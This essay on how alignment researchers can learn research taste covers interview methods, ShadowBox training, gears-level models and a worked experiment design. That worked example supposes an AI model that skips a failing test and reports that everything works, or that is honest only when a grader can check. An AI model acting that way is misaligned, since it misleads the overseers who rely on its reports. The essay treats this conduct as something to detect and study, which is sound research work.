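Many alignment questions can't be settled by experiment. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) suggests that people can still learn to judge arguments about them. Experts may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true, but they can often agree on whether a particular objection to it succeeds. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts about AI safety, decision theory, philosophy and politics. Experts rated each critique on qualities such as its correctness and how central the point it attacked was to the argument.

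One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, but the AI model Claude Opus 4 judged it to be strong. Another critique points out that calling all her beliefs true is a moral claim if some of them are about what people ought to do. The same experts scored it 0.95, 1 and 1.

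Three of the raters differed from the main rater, Emery Cooper, by an average of 0.14 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5, the best AI model tested, differed by about 0.21. We can't directly compare these figures with the agreement rates in TASTE. Many of the critiques were plainly weak, which makes agreement easier. The raters were also a small group who discussed some of their disagreements, although the comparison used Cooper's ratings from before any revision. Even so, when an objection misreads the argument it targets, a teacher can point to the mistake. A student could get useful feedback on dozens of arguments in a week, even if nobody knows the answers to the underlying questions.

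### Whose taste does a student learn?

Alignment researchers also disagree about which kinds of research are worth doing. Some prefer work that experiments can check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is especially optimistic about using AI for research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. AI systems could do much of that research, and it might help with the "conceptual alignment research" that is harder to evaluate.

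Others think the field has drifted towards whatever is easy to check. *The Field of AI Alignment* compares most AI safety researchers to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It accuses them of choosing easy problems over those that could plausibly determine whether humanity survives. The essay largely assumes this is true and acknowledges that many people disagree.

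*abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* takes a similar view and applies it to training. It describes the most important problems as "illegible", which makes it harder to get funding or mentorship for them. It tells newcomers to study what others have learned but defer to them as little as possible, and advises mentors to give abstract guidance that leaves students room to find new ways of thinking. The author acknowledges giving no evidence and, after about a decade of work on the hard problem, doesn't know whether the mentoring succeeded.

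Researchers who favour conceptual work also differ in taste. In the comments on *abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, a reader suggested that the author, who had likened some theoretical research to "mathematicians screwing around", debate people who think more highly of it. The author was willing but unsure whether there was a real disagreement.

TASTE can't settle any of this, because all 135 of its proposals were for short empirical projects. The instructions for generating them excluded most interpretability research and required the ideas to be useful to Anthropic. The judges had to imagine they were mentors choosing projects for Anthropic's fellowship. A student who trained on their answers would learn what mentors in that programme like, which would help someone who wants to join it. But if the critics are right, the student would also become confident in choosing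 between projects that hardly matter. Training on the critics' preferences would carry a similar risk, and there would be fewer experiments to reveal mistakes.

When Baig and colleagues gave AI models examples of the researchers' past choices, the models often just learned which techniques a particular researcher liked. A student who wants to please a mentor could easily do the same.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the hardest problems of future AI systems already appear in some form in current ones. If they do, what researchers learn from quick experiments now can apply to later systems. One reason for doubt, given in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), is that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers therefore have to measure substitutes, such as honesty, and hope that these indicate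 whether the system would cause such harm. The paper also describes choosing between research directions as a task that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If that is right, asking more researchers won't help much, since they will tend to make the same mistakes.

A training programme could at least collect judgments from both camps, keep them separate and tell students which camp each one came from. A student who can predict what each camp will think of a proposal has learned something about the field, even if nobody can yet tell them which camp is right.

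### Which decisions have an answer to learn from

Mentors can safely score students on decisions that an experiment will soon settle. For choices of research direction, they can record a student's reasons and predictions, but usually can't tell whether the choice was right. The table lists common decisions roughly in order of how soon feedback arrives, with a rough estimate of how reliable that feedback is.

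| Decision | Time until feedback | Source of feedback | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this bug fixed? | Minutes | Running the code | High, if the test covers the bug |
| Does this objection to an argument succeed? | Minutes to hours | Other experts' ratings | Fairly good for clear cases, though experts may share blind spots |
| Which of two short project proposals is better? | Hours | Other researchers' opinions | Near chance overall; better for confident judgments after discussion |
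| What will this experiment show? | Hours to days | The result | High for what happened, lower for why |
| Which of two methods will score better on a benchmark? | Immediate for past papers; days to months for new ideas | Measured results | High for the benchmark, lower for real usefulness |
| Will this idea make a good paper? | Months | Reviews of the finished work | Moderate, because execution and reviewers' tastes also matter |
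| Was this research agenda worth pursuing? | Years | Later progress and colleagues' opinions | Low, and the camps disagree about what counts as progress |
| Will this safety method work on much more advanced AI? | Unknown, perhaps too late to help | Substitute measures on current AI models | Unknown |

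## Drawing out an experienced researcher's reasoning

Even when nobody will know for years whether a research decision was right, a student can learn how experienced researchers make such decisions. Asking them for their rules works badly, because experts often decide by recognising a situation and can't easily say what they recognised. They can also be sincerely mistaken about their own thinking, like the chess players who believed they were looking for another checkmate.

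Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, use a model developed from interviews with fire commanders to explain why expert reasoning is difficult to draw out. A commander first recognizes the fire as a typical case of some kind, which brings to mind the goals, what to watch, what to expect next and the usual response. The commander may imagine carrying out that response, then adjust it or move on to the next most typical one, but never compares two options side by side. If a researcher chooses projects in a similar way, asking about their criteria for comparing projects will lead them to describe a comparison they didn't make.

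General questions also tend to miss the most valuable knowledge. Klein and MacGregor point out that many problems experts solve are routine, and that expertise often shows only in rare cases that textbooks don't cover. A researcher who gives general advice may mostly repeat what textbooks say.

### Interviewing someone about one decision

Psychologists call it elicitation when they draw out knowledge that an expert uses but doesn't normally state. Klein and colleagues developed the critical-decision interview for this purpose. It concerns a single past event and goes over it several times:

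1. Choose a real decision where experience mattered, preferably from the past three months. Mistakes are good choices.
2. Let the expert tell the whole story with few interruptions.
3. Go through it again and build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each point.
4. Wherever the expert's view of the situation changed, ask what they noticed, what they were trying to achieve and what they expected to happen next.
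5. Wherever they could have acted differently, ask which options they dropped and why, and what someone with less experience might have done or missed.

The interviewer can also ask what information the expert wished they had, or whether the situation reminded them of an earlier one. One fire commander ordered a crowd to move back after remembering a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

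When asked why they abandoned a project, an alignment researcher may say only that the method wasn't going to scale. The interviewer can use a timeline of the week they abandoned it to find out which graph or conversation changed the researcher's mind, what they had expected to see instead, and why a new student would have carried on.

Interviewers have used the method with paramedics, design engineers and tank platoon leaders. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes its use with programmers expert at debugging complex systems, who are probably the most like machine-learning researchers of these groups.

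A knowledge audit collects the same sort of material as an interview about a single case, but across many cases. The interviewer asks for examples of particular skills, such as spotting an anomaly, and records which cues the expert used and why a novice would find them hard to pick up. *Cognitive skills training* (Klein, Borders, Newsome et al., 2018) cites a later method that combines the audit with the critical-decision interview. If several researchers independently mention the same cue, a mentor has a better reason to teach it than if it came from one good story.

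### ShadowBox: comparing reasons with a panel

Experts rarely have time to coach every student. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in New York City's fire department, developed a way around this while preparing firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes his method. A trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each stop, the trainee ranks typically three to six options and writes down the reasons. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and writes down what the experts noticed that the trainee missed. When the experts can't agree, the trainee also sees a minority view. The panel only has to record its rankings and reasons once, in advance, and any number of people can then train with them.

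The options that trainees rank can be goals, cues to watch or information to seek, as well as actions. Klein and Borders think questions about these often work better than questions about actions. When they asked child protection workers what to do next, the workers tried to follow official guidelines. Questions about priorities and cues showed a much sharper difference between highly skilled workers and ordinary ones. Likewise, a researcher asked what to do next may say "run a baseline" because they know they ought to, and may reveal more when asked which part of a graph worries them.

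Klein and Borders trace part of the idea to a 1950 study in which Bloom and Broder gave college students who struggled with difficult multiple-choice tests a record of successful students thinking aloud. The successful students treated each question as a problem to solve, and eliminated wrong answers when they didn't know the right one. Bloom and Broder thought the struggling students had to discover the difference themselves, so they gave no advice about how to do better, and the struggling students' scores rose.

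### How well it has worked

Hintze tested the method on 29 fire officers who had become lieutenants within the previous year. All of them worked through four scenarios in a day, but only 14 saw the experts' answers. On the last scenario, those 14 scored 86.9 for how closely their rankings matched the experts', and the other 15 scored 73.6. Hintze didn't account for their starting scores, so the groups may have differed from the beginning.

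Klein and Borders then tried ShadowBox without anyone leading a discussion. They wrote four scenarios, each with three or four decision points, to teach soldiers to win civilians' trust. They measured how often a trainee's first choice matched the panel's.

| Group | Average or approximate time | First scenario | Last scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Marines who saw the panel's answers | 3 hours | 46% | 59% |
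| 31 Marines who did not | 3 hours | about 53% | 44% |
| 30 Army lieutenants who saw the answers on a tablet | 47 minutes | 48% | 58% |

The Marines who saw the panel's answers gained 13 percentage points, or about half a decision per scenario, and their final score was about a third higher than the other group's. (Klein and Borders give this difference as 28%, but that is how much these Marines improved over their own first score.) Both the gain and the difference between the groups are unlikely to be pure chance.

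The other Marines' starting score of 53% is an estimate from the individual gains and losses in the paper. If it is right, much of the final gap arose because these Marines got worse. Three hours of writing may have tired them, or the drop may have been luck, since one scenario contains only a few decisions. The groups also differed by base. Klein and Borders describe random assignment at both Camp Lejeune and Camp Pendleton, but everyone who saw the panel's answers was at Lejeune, while about half of the others were at Pendleton. Klein and Borders found no clear difference between the bases.

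The Army trial had no comparison group, and everyone took the scenarios in the same order. The last scenario may have been slightly easier for this group, although the Marines' results suggest that the first and last were about equally hard.

A higher score means only that a trainee agreed more with the panel. Klein and Borders didn't measure how the soldiers later treated civilians, and they didn't score the written reasons, which they consider the main source of learning. They started with eight experts and removed five whose answers didn't fit the trust-building approach. This was sensible, because the five had plenty of combat experience but little experience of cooperating with civilians. Still, the trial shows that people can learn the outlook of three selected experts in an afternoon, but not that the outlook is right. Both researchers had ties to a company called ShadowBox LLC, so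 they had a stake in the method, and they report no independent trial.

Broader evidence comes from a 2013 meta-analysis of training based on cognitive task analysis, the general name for methods that draw out how experts think. It found an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations over courses whose content came from other sources. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took the expert-based training would score higher than about 81% of the people who took the other courses. However, the meta-analysis included few studies, and the benefit varied substantially with the method and the kind of training. The benefit also depends on the experts knowing something worth teaching, which is less certain for choosing a research agenda than for debugging an experiment.

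### What alignment researchers have already published

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah advises students to interview the researchers around them about why they work on their problems, how they pick them and what their "big picture" of research is. Olah suggests writing up a great interview if the researcher agrees. These questions are a good way to learn someone's worldview, but they tend to produce the general answers that a critical-decision interview is meant to avoid. A student could start with Olah's questions and then ask about the last time the researcher nearly chose a different problem.

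Another writer conducted structured interviews with Neel Nanda, Lauro Langosco and a third researcher, spoke informally with several more, and combined their answers into an account of research skill. In this account, the hard parts are taste, suspicion of one's own results, and communication. The account is useful to beginners, but merging the interviews removed most of the individual decisions, so readers can't see where the researchers disagreed or which cues they used.

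In *How to do conceptual research*, Nguyen (2024) came closer to a critical-decision interview by asking Caspar Oesterheld how he arrived at several ideas. One was surrogate goals, a proposal to change an AI system's goals so that threats against it do less harm. Over two years, Oesterheld had spent the equivalent of six months' full-time work on bargaining between powerful AI systems. Much of that time went into narrower projects, but on most days he also thought about the larger problem. The idea came in a conversation with Tobias Baumann that began with "the usual loops". They were considering how to give an AI system values that would help it bargain, and worrying that this was just another kind of aggression. Then Oesterheld wondered whether they could make the change less bad for the other side.

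He concludes from this that going back over old arguments can be worthwhile, even though a new angle on a familiar argument usually fails. He would have missed surrogate goals if he had refused to do it. A list of rules would probably omit this lesson, and a novice might think that someone doing this was stuck. The interview doesn't explain how to tell when going back over an argument is productive, so a second interviewer could ask Oesterheld about a time he was right to stop.

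Journals record decisions before anyone knows how they turned out, and they can preserve reasoning that an interview a year later might reduce to a single sentence about changing direction. In *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, Kwa published notes on several projects in November and December 2023. On 25 November Kwa planned to keep working on circuit discovery (finding the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular task), partly because it might help remove dangerous abilities from AI models. Three days later Kwa found a paper that already did more than half of what the work was eventually meant to achieve. Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, also suggested that anyone who wanted to remove abilities should perhaps work on that directly. Kwa concluded that it would be necessary to choose between the two goals.

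Kwa had earlier spent a year on a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of aligning very capable AI. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses what went wrong. The team's mentor, Nate Soares, met with them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. According to Kwa, Soares didn't share most of his detailed models because they might also help people build more capable AI. The team dropped several directions as intractable or irrelevant and, in Kwa's view, learned very little from doing so. Kwa did learn to think more concretely about cognition, and thinks seeing all of Soares's models would probably have helped, but isn't sure. This is mainly one person's account, though Soares later added his perspective. It suggests that a student can spend a lot of time with an experienced researcher without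 learning how that researcher makes decisions.

Kwa's two accounts could provide some initial entries for a knowledge audit. Kwa was still a junior researcher, so more experienced people would need to check whether they use the same cues and how they would respond to them.

| Cue | Where it came up | What a newcomer might do | A possible better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mentor permits a project but isn't excited by it | Soares accepted two side projects that he didn't find very promising, and Kwa worked on them on and off for months | Treat permission as a recommendation | Ask how the mentor would rank it against other projects |
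| A project is mainly a step towards something else | Circuit discovery as a way to remove abilities | Keep improving the tool | Ask whether there is a more direct route |
| A team keeps dropping its research directions | The year at MIRI | Look for another direction of the same kind | Show the plan to an outsider sooner |

The entry about outsiders comes from a later conversation in which Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier.

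LessWrong's page on research taste lists more than two dozen posts, including one by Ethan Perez on selecting projects and one by Mark Xu on theoretical research. A training programme that wanted cases could start with these posts and ask the writers about decisions they mention only briefly.

### Turning a real decision into an exercise

Another entry in Kwa's journal concerns KataGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go. Kwa and Adrià Garriga-Alonso wanted to learn how KataGo plans ahead. They tried to make it play the worst possible move instead of the best by training a "mask" that alters selected parts of the network. If a small change was enough, it might show where the planning happens.

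A ShadowBox scenario could stop just after the first training runs. The mask is sparse, so it alters very little, yet the network now picks moves that are almost the worst available by KataGo's own evaluation. The trainee has to decide what to do next. No panel has judged this case, so the ranking and reasons here are invented to show what a finished item might look like.

| Option | Panel's rank | Panel's reason |
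|---|---|---|
| Look at the moves the altered network plays in a range of positions | 1 | The score shows that the moves are bad but not how the network finds them. A very simple rule might score just as well, and looking is cheap. |
| Study the altered parts to see how they plan | 2 | This could explain the result, but it assumes that there is some planning to find. |
| Repeat the training from different random starting points | 3 | It would show whether the result is stable. A simple rule could also appear every time. |
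| Train an even sparser mask | 4 | It improves a number before anyone knows what the number means. |

The item would also include a minority view. One panellist might rank the second option first, because studying so few altered parts could take just an hour and would expose a simple rule too.

Trainees would write down their own reasons before seeing any of this, then list what the panel noticed that they had missed. The important cue here is that the result is suspiciously easy. A beginner may see both the sparse mask and the good score as good news, while someone more experienced may wonder whether such a small change could redirect a planning process.

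The trainee would then learn that Kwa had become suspicious, adapted some software to display the moves, and discovered that the network always played in the top left or bottom left corner. Kwa wished this check had come earlier. The scenario would stop a second time here and offer the trainee options such as giving up the project or changing the training. Kwa decided that the next run should allow moves only on the third line from the edge or further in, then set the project aside for a while to work on circuit discovery.

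The first stop makes a good exercise partly because the outcome supports one of the answers. Kwa's later choice between circuit discovery and removing abilities has no known answer, and a panel would probably disagree about it. That choice would still be worth including, as long as trainees saw the whole range of the panel's opinions.

### How it can go wrong

People remember their decisions as tidier than they were, which can be a problem in interviews. One example is Oesterheld's account of a second idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, which is roughly that agents who reason alike may have grounds to cooperate even if they can never interact. He had the idea within about a day of a call on related subjects, and it now seems so obvious to him that he finds it hard to imagine not having it. This makes it difficult for him to say what someone else would have missed. For a third idea,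 the interview gives a neat series of steps, labelled "highly idealised".

Klein and MacGregor found that people seemed to remember critical incidents well even after a year, perhaps because lives had sometimes been at stake. Few research decisions are that vivid. Klein and MacGregor also checked their notes against tapes of the interviews, but tapes can only confirm what an expert said, not what the expert was thinking during the incident. Alignment researchers' memories are easier to check because they leave behind dated messages, code and plots. An interviewer can first build a timeline from those records, then ask about any mismatches with the researcher's account.

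A panel can also be too small, or its members too alike. When ten alignment researchers judged project proposals for the TASTE benchmark, they agreed barely more often than chance. One mentor's ranking of four options might therefore reflect mostly that mentor's own views, and another panel of three could easily reverse it. Several researchers should rank the options separately before they discuss them. If a programme then removes anyone who disagrees, as Klein and Borders did, it should tell students which outlook the remaining panel represents.

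Finally, a student can match the panel's choice for the wrong reason. A few weeks after the KataGo discovery, Kwa was testing a circuit-discovery method on a small network with a known circuit of 11 connections. The method got almost perfect results with only two. Kwa suspected a bug, wrote more and more tests, and spent much of a week confused, but the code was right. The method replaces a connection's normal activity with its activity on another input to see whether the network still works. One part of this network produced the same output for every valid input, so replacing that output changed nothing.

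Suppose a student had chosen to look at KataGo's moves because surprising results are usually bugs. The student would have matched the panel, but might then have spent the same week writing tests. Another student might have made the same choice because a good score doesn't show how a network achieved it. That student would have had a reason to examine what the two connections were doing, and might have found the explanation sooner.

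A mentor can use the written reasons to tell which kind of student they have, but students can also copy the panel's phrases. A better check is to change the scenario so that the panel's reason no longer applies. In a second version of the KataGo item, the researcher could already have examined fifty positions and found a different, cleverly bad move in each. Looking at the moves should then no longer come first, and a student who still ranks it first has learned the panel's answer without the reason behind it.

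## Writing down a mental model that can be wrong

Researchers can test their own reasons much as the second KataGo exercise tests a student's. They write out why they expect something to happen, in enough detail to tell when that reason would stop applying and which results would contradict it.

Suppose a researcher believes that training an AI model to answer short factual questions honestly will also make it report honestly on long tasks. The training rewards correct answers and admissions of ignorance, and penalises confident mistakes. The long tasks are programming jobs that take hours and end with a written report, and the researcher worries that a model will get stuck on a failing test, skip it and report that everything works. "Honesty will generalise" is only a hunch, because it includes no reason why training on short questions should affect reports on long tasks.

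### Gears-level models

Alignment researchers often ask each other for a "gears-level model", which is roughly a mental model in which no part could be changed without changing others. The term comes from Valentine's *Gears in understanding*, which describes a closed box with a gear at each end. If you turn the left gear, the right one might turn either way, and you have to take the word of someone who has looked inside. Once the box is open, you can follow the motion from gear to gear. If your answer then differs from theirs, either they are wrong or you have misunderstood one of the gears.

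Valentine suggests three tests for whether a mental model is *gears level*. If the model turned out to be false, how much else could you infer? How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is right but one part is different? If you forgot one part, could you work it out from the rest? A pupil who adds 25 and 18 and carries the 1 only because the teacher said so fails the last test, while a pupil who knows that the 1 stands for ten could work out the rule again after forgetting it. The Alignment Forum's entry on the term says that these tests don't fully define it.

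Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) comes closer to a definition. A gears-level model makes predictions about a system's internals that could be false even if the model predicted all the system's outward behaviour correctly. Wentworth's main example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in almost a century of economic data in which high inflation went with low unemployment. The pattern broke down in the 1970s, when central banks pursued more inflation and people came to expect it. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted this using simple models of how individuals form expectations. Patterns in the behaviour of current AI models could break down similarly once developers change their training methods.

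Researchers can sometimes examine the internals of an AI model. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability partly by its aim of producing causal explanations that could be shown to be false.

Working out the gears takes time, and it isn't always worth it. Wentworth's *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019) describes an experiment in which groups moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. They often found the best settings by trial and error, but hardly improved at predicting how fast the wheel would roll with other settings. That is fine for someone who needs one fast wheel, but a researcher who wants to know how future AI models will behave needs an understanding that applies to new cases. Valentine also stresses that having gears doesn't make a mental model accurate,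 so one that passes all three tests can still be wrong.

### From a hunch to predictions

A researcher can turn a hunch into an explicit mental model in six steps:

1. Name the parts.
2. Say what affects what.
3. State what people would observe if this were true, preferably including something inside the system.
4. Name the best rival explanations.
5. Give each prediction a probability.
6. Name the result that would end the project.

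In the honesty example, the parts are what the AI model internally registers as true, what it says, and the training. The researcher thinks that training strengthens the link between the first two, and that the AI model uses the same link when it writes a report. The researcher therefore expects that if a test fails during a long task, the AI model will register the failure, still have this information hours later, and mention it in the report.

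Writing this out reveals two assumptions hidden in the hunch, either of which could easily be false. The first is that the AI model keeps track of the failure for hours. The second is that answering a question uses the same link as writing a report.

To get predictions, the researcher plants a failure in each long task, such as a test that no program could pass, and compares the trained AI model with the original:

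- When a grader will check the logs, the trained AI model will admit the failure at least 10 percentage points more often.
- It will improve by at least as much when it has good reason to think that nobody can check.
- A probe (a simple classifier that reads an AI model's internal activity) that has learned to tell true short answers from false ones will also tell honest reports from dishonest ones at least 75% of the time.

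There are two obvious rival explanations. The AI model may have learned to be honest only when someone asks a single question and expects a one-line answer. Or it may have learned to please the grader. Every training question had a known answer, so telling the truth and pleasing the grader always earned the same reward, and the training results can't show which the AI model learned.

The researcher lists rival explanations before assigning probabilities, because a prediction can come true even if the explanation behind it is wrong. They first estimate how likely each explanation is, then how likely each prediction would be if that explanation were true. The numbers here are invented.

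| | Honesty carries over | It learned the question format | It learned to please the grader | Something else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% | |
| More admissions when a grader can check | 80% | 10% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| More admissions when nobody can check | 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| The probe works on reports | 60% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 39% |

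Each overall figure is a weighted average. For the first prediction, it is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.50. A researcher who says 80% has forgotten that the mental model might be wrong.

The table also shows which experiment is worth running. Testing only the first prediction, as many people would, can't distinguish honesty from pleasing the grader. If that prediction comes true, the probability that honesty carries over rises from 35% to 56% (0.28 divided by 0.50), but the probability that the AI model learned to please the grader also rises, from 20% to 32%, so honesty is still 1.75 times as likely. If the second prediction comes true instead, the probabilities are 78% for honesty and about 6% for pleasing the grader.

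Nanda thinks researchers should normally put most of their probability on explanations they haven't thought of yet, at least while they are still exploring. By that standard, 15% for "something else" is much too low.

### An experiment that separates the rivals

The researcher can vary how the AI model reports on its work and, at the same time, what happens to the logs. After each task, the AI model either writes a full report or answers a short question, such as "Did every test pass?" Half the time the logs go to a grader, and half the time the AI model sees that they have been erased. The table shows the conditions in which each explanation predicts that the AI model will be more honest than the original AI model.

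| Explanation | Short question, logs kept | Full report, logs kept | Short question, logs erased | Full report, logs erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty carries over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It learned the question format | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| It learned to please the grader | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first column doesn't distinguish between the explanations, and it is also the most similar to the training. If the AI model improves only there, both rival explanations may be partly true. If it admits a failure when asked the short question but omits it from reports on similar tasks, forgetting is probably not the problem.

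The weak point of this design is that the AI model may suspect a test. An AI model that acts only to please the grader will also improve in all four columns if it thinks someone is still watching after the logs disappear. The researcher would have to check its reasoning for signs of suspicion, or use failures that arose in ordinary work.

The last column matters most, so the researcher might decide to stop if admissions there rise by less than 5 points. Whether this is a good rule depends on the number of tasks. If the original AI model admits 60% of failures and the training does nothing, luck alone would produce a rise of 5 points or more nearly one time in four with 100 tasks for each AI model, and about one time in thirteen with 400 tasks each. The rule is best settled beforehand, because after a disappointing result the researcher can always find a reason to continue, for example that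 the training was too short.

### Does explaining things help?

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on alignment researchers, but psychologists have studied parts of it. The largest body of evidence is on self-explanation, in which learners explain the material to themselves. *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (Clearing House Unterricht, Technical University of Munich, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, which found that prompting people to explain improved their learning by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. The average person who received prompts did better than about 71% of those who didn't.

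Most of these studies compared self-explanation with no extra explanation, and the benefit in those was 0.67. When the other group received an instructor's explanation, the benefit was 0.35, though only six comparisons were of this kind. The type of prompt also seems to matter. According to Clearing House Unterricht, prompts about the meaning of a concept had an average effect of 0.87, and prompts to justify something had an average effect of 0.42. Prompts to think about one's own thinking had an effect of 0.19, which could be due to chance. These figures come from different studies, so something other than the prompt could explain the gaps, but they suggest asking a researcher how the honesty training is supposed to work before asking them to defend it.

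The true benefits are probably smaller. TUM also summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of learning prompts in general, where correcting for unpublished studies reduced the average effect from 0.39 to 0.22. In mathematics, self-explanation improved students' understanding of concepts by about 0.33 on immediate tests, but this benefit was gone in experiments that tested them a week to a month later. The students kept some of their improved ability to solve new kinds of problem.

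A bigger difficulty is that these students were learning things somebody already understood, so a student who explained an equation wrongly would soon get a wrong answer. Without that check, an alignment researcher can explain a false idea fluently for years.

Explaining may still help researchers notice what they don't know. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as toilets and combination locks, and become less confident when asked to explain how the objects work. Explaining also exposed the two hidden assumptions about honesty training.

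### Reflecting before a diagnosis

Medical researchers have tested a method closer to naming rivals, called deliberate reflection. Doctors write down a first diagnosis, then list the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those they would expect but don't see. They do the same for alternative diagnoses before making a final choice. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews that rank the method among the most successful ways of improving diagnosis. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies of reasoning tools and found small improvements.

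Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, tested a version of it on 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to diagnose a skin condition from a photograph. They then either reflected for three and a half minutes or did a word-search puzzle, and gave a final diagnosis. Across 12 photographs, students who reflected got 49.7% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% for the others.

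About half of this difference existed before anyone reflected, since the two groups' first diagnoses were 46.0% and 40.5% correct. Reflection raised one group's accuracy by 3.8 points, while the other group's fell by 2.1, a relative benefit of less than one photograph in 12. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each condition, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Reflection didn't clearly make the students' confidence more realistic either. On the six hardest photographs, students who reflected were right 23% of the time but rated their confidence at 59%. Listing evidence against an idea is apparently not enough to prevent overconfidence, which is one reason to check probabilities against results, for instance with Brier scores.

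A larger trial, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), found no benefit from reflection. Its researchers had earlier reviewed the field and found reflection the most consistently successful approach. The trial randomly assigned 186 students to diagnose four written cases by first impression, or to reflect and list either two or six alternative diagnoses before giving a final one. First impressions were right 47% of the time. Final diagnoses were right 42% of the time with two alternatives and 41% with six, a difference from first impressions that could be due to chance. Students switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one 30 times and from the right one to a wrong one 40 times.

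However, the students' lists included the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases. They could think of it but couldn't tell that it was right. Like the intelligence analysts, they had no way to collect more evidence, whereas a researcher can follow step 4 with an experiment like the one with the erased logs. The trial also suggests that asking for two rivals is enough. Students asked for six alternatives listed three on average, and their lists included the right answer no more often.

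Reflection may work better for people who know more. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Mamede and colleagues in which deliberate thought made qualified doctors in training more accurate on complex cases and medical students less accurate. This fits the evidence from chess that finding the flaw in a plan depends heavily on knowledge. A newcomer will probably need a mentor's help to write a useful list of rivals.

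### When words get in the way

Putting a perception into words can also do harm. In a well-known experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery, and half of them then described the robber. Those who described him were worse at picking him out from eight photographs. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, and *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* reports that a meta-analysis and a large-scale study both confirmed it.

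In that large replication, by Alogna and colleagues, the effect depended on timing. People who described the robber immediately after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who didn't describe him. People who waited 20 minutes and described him shortly before seeing the photographs were 16 points less likely. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* found the effect again with new materials, in both age groups.

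The harm may be greater for experts. *Let's talk about faces* cites earlier work in which the effect was larger among people who were better at perceiving faces. But the effect doesn't always occur, and *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that describing a face sometimes helps people recognise it. The Brazilian students became no worse at diagnosing skin conditions after listing what they saw, and radiologists seem to have benefited from describing their search aloud.

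According to *Remembering Social Events*, most research suggests that describing a face leaves the memory of it intact. Describing the face makes people concentrate on details, and they keep doing so when they need to take in the whole face. If something similar happens with training curves or transcripts, a researcher should look at them and record a quick judgment before writing any explanation. This takes a few seconds, and over time it shows whether the quick judgments or the explanations are right more often.

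When a researcher's explicit model and gut feeling disagree, the researcher shouldn't automatically trust either one. Nanda hopes that the explicit knowledge researchers use to check their gut feelings will become a gears-level model, but he also takes unease seriously. When an attractive hypothesis feels shaky, he tries to identify which part feels wrong, works out what that flaw would predict, and designs an experiment to test it. In the honesty example, the trained AI model might admit more failures but seem too eager to do so. If it has learned that graders like confessions, it should also confess to faults that don't exist. The researcher can check by adding tasks in which nothing went wrong.

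### Mental models that only look explicit

A mental model can look precise on paper and still be impossible to refute. Suppose the researcher would conclude that honesty generalises if reports became more honest, that the training was too weak if nothing changed, and that honesty generalises "partly" if reports improved only when a grader could check them. The researcher would then continue the same research whatever the result. Writing the intended conclusion beside each possible result before the experiment makes this problem easy to spot.

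Extra detail can hide the same problem. The researcher might draw a diagram in which training affects "honesty features", which affect a "self-model", which affects the report. If removing the self-model changes none of the predictions, it adds nothing until someone can say what they would expect to see if it were missing.

Borrowed vocabulary is harder to notice in oneself. "The training instils honest values, which generalise out of distribution" only restates the original hunch, though it sounds like a mechanism. In plain words, it means that the AI model will be honest in new situations because it has become honest.

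Nanda writes in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that he first thought advanced AI was frightening because intelligence is important and smart people are worried. Later he could explain how training might produce a network with a different goal from the one its developers intended, and why it might then seek power. He points out that this explanation still takes a lot on trust, including that such networks are possible at all. Researchers could mark each part of a mental model as something they have tested, worked out themselves or taken from someone else.

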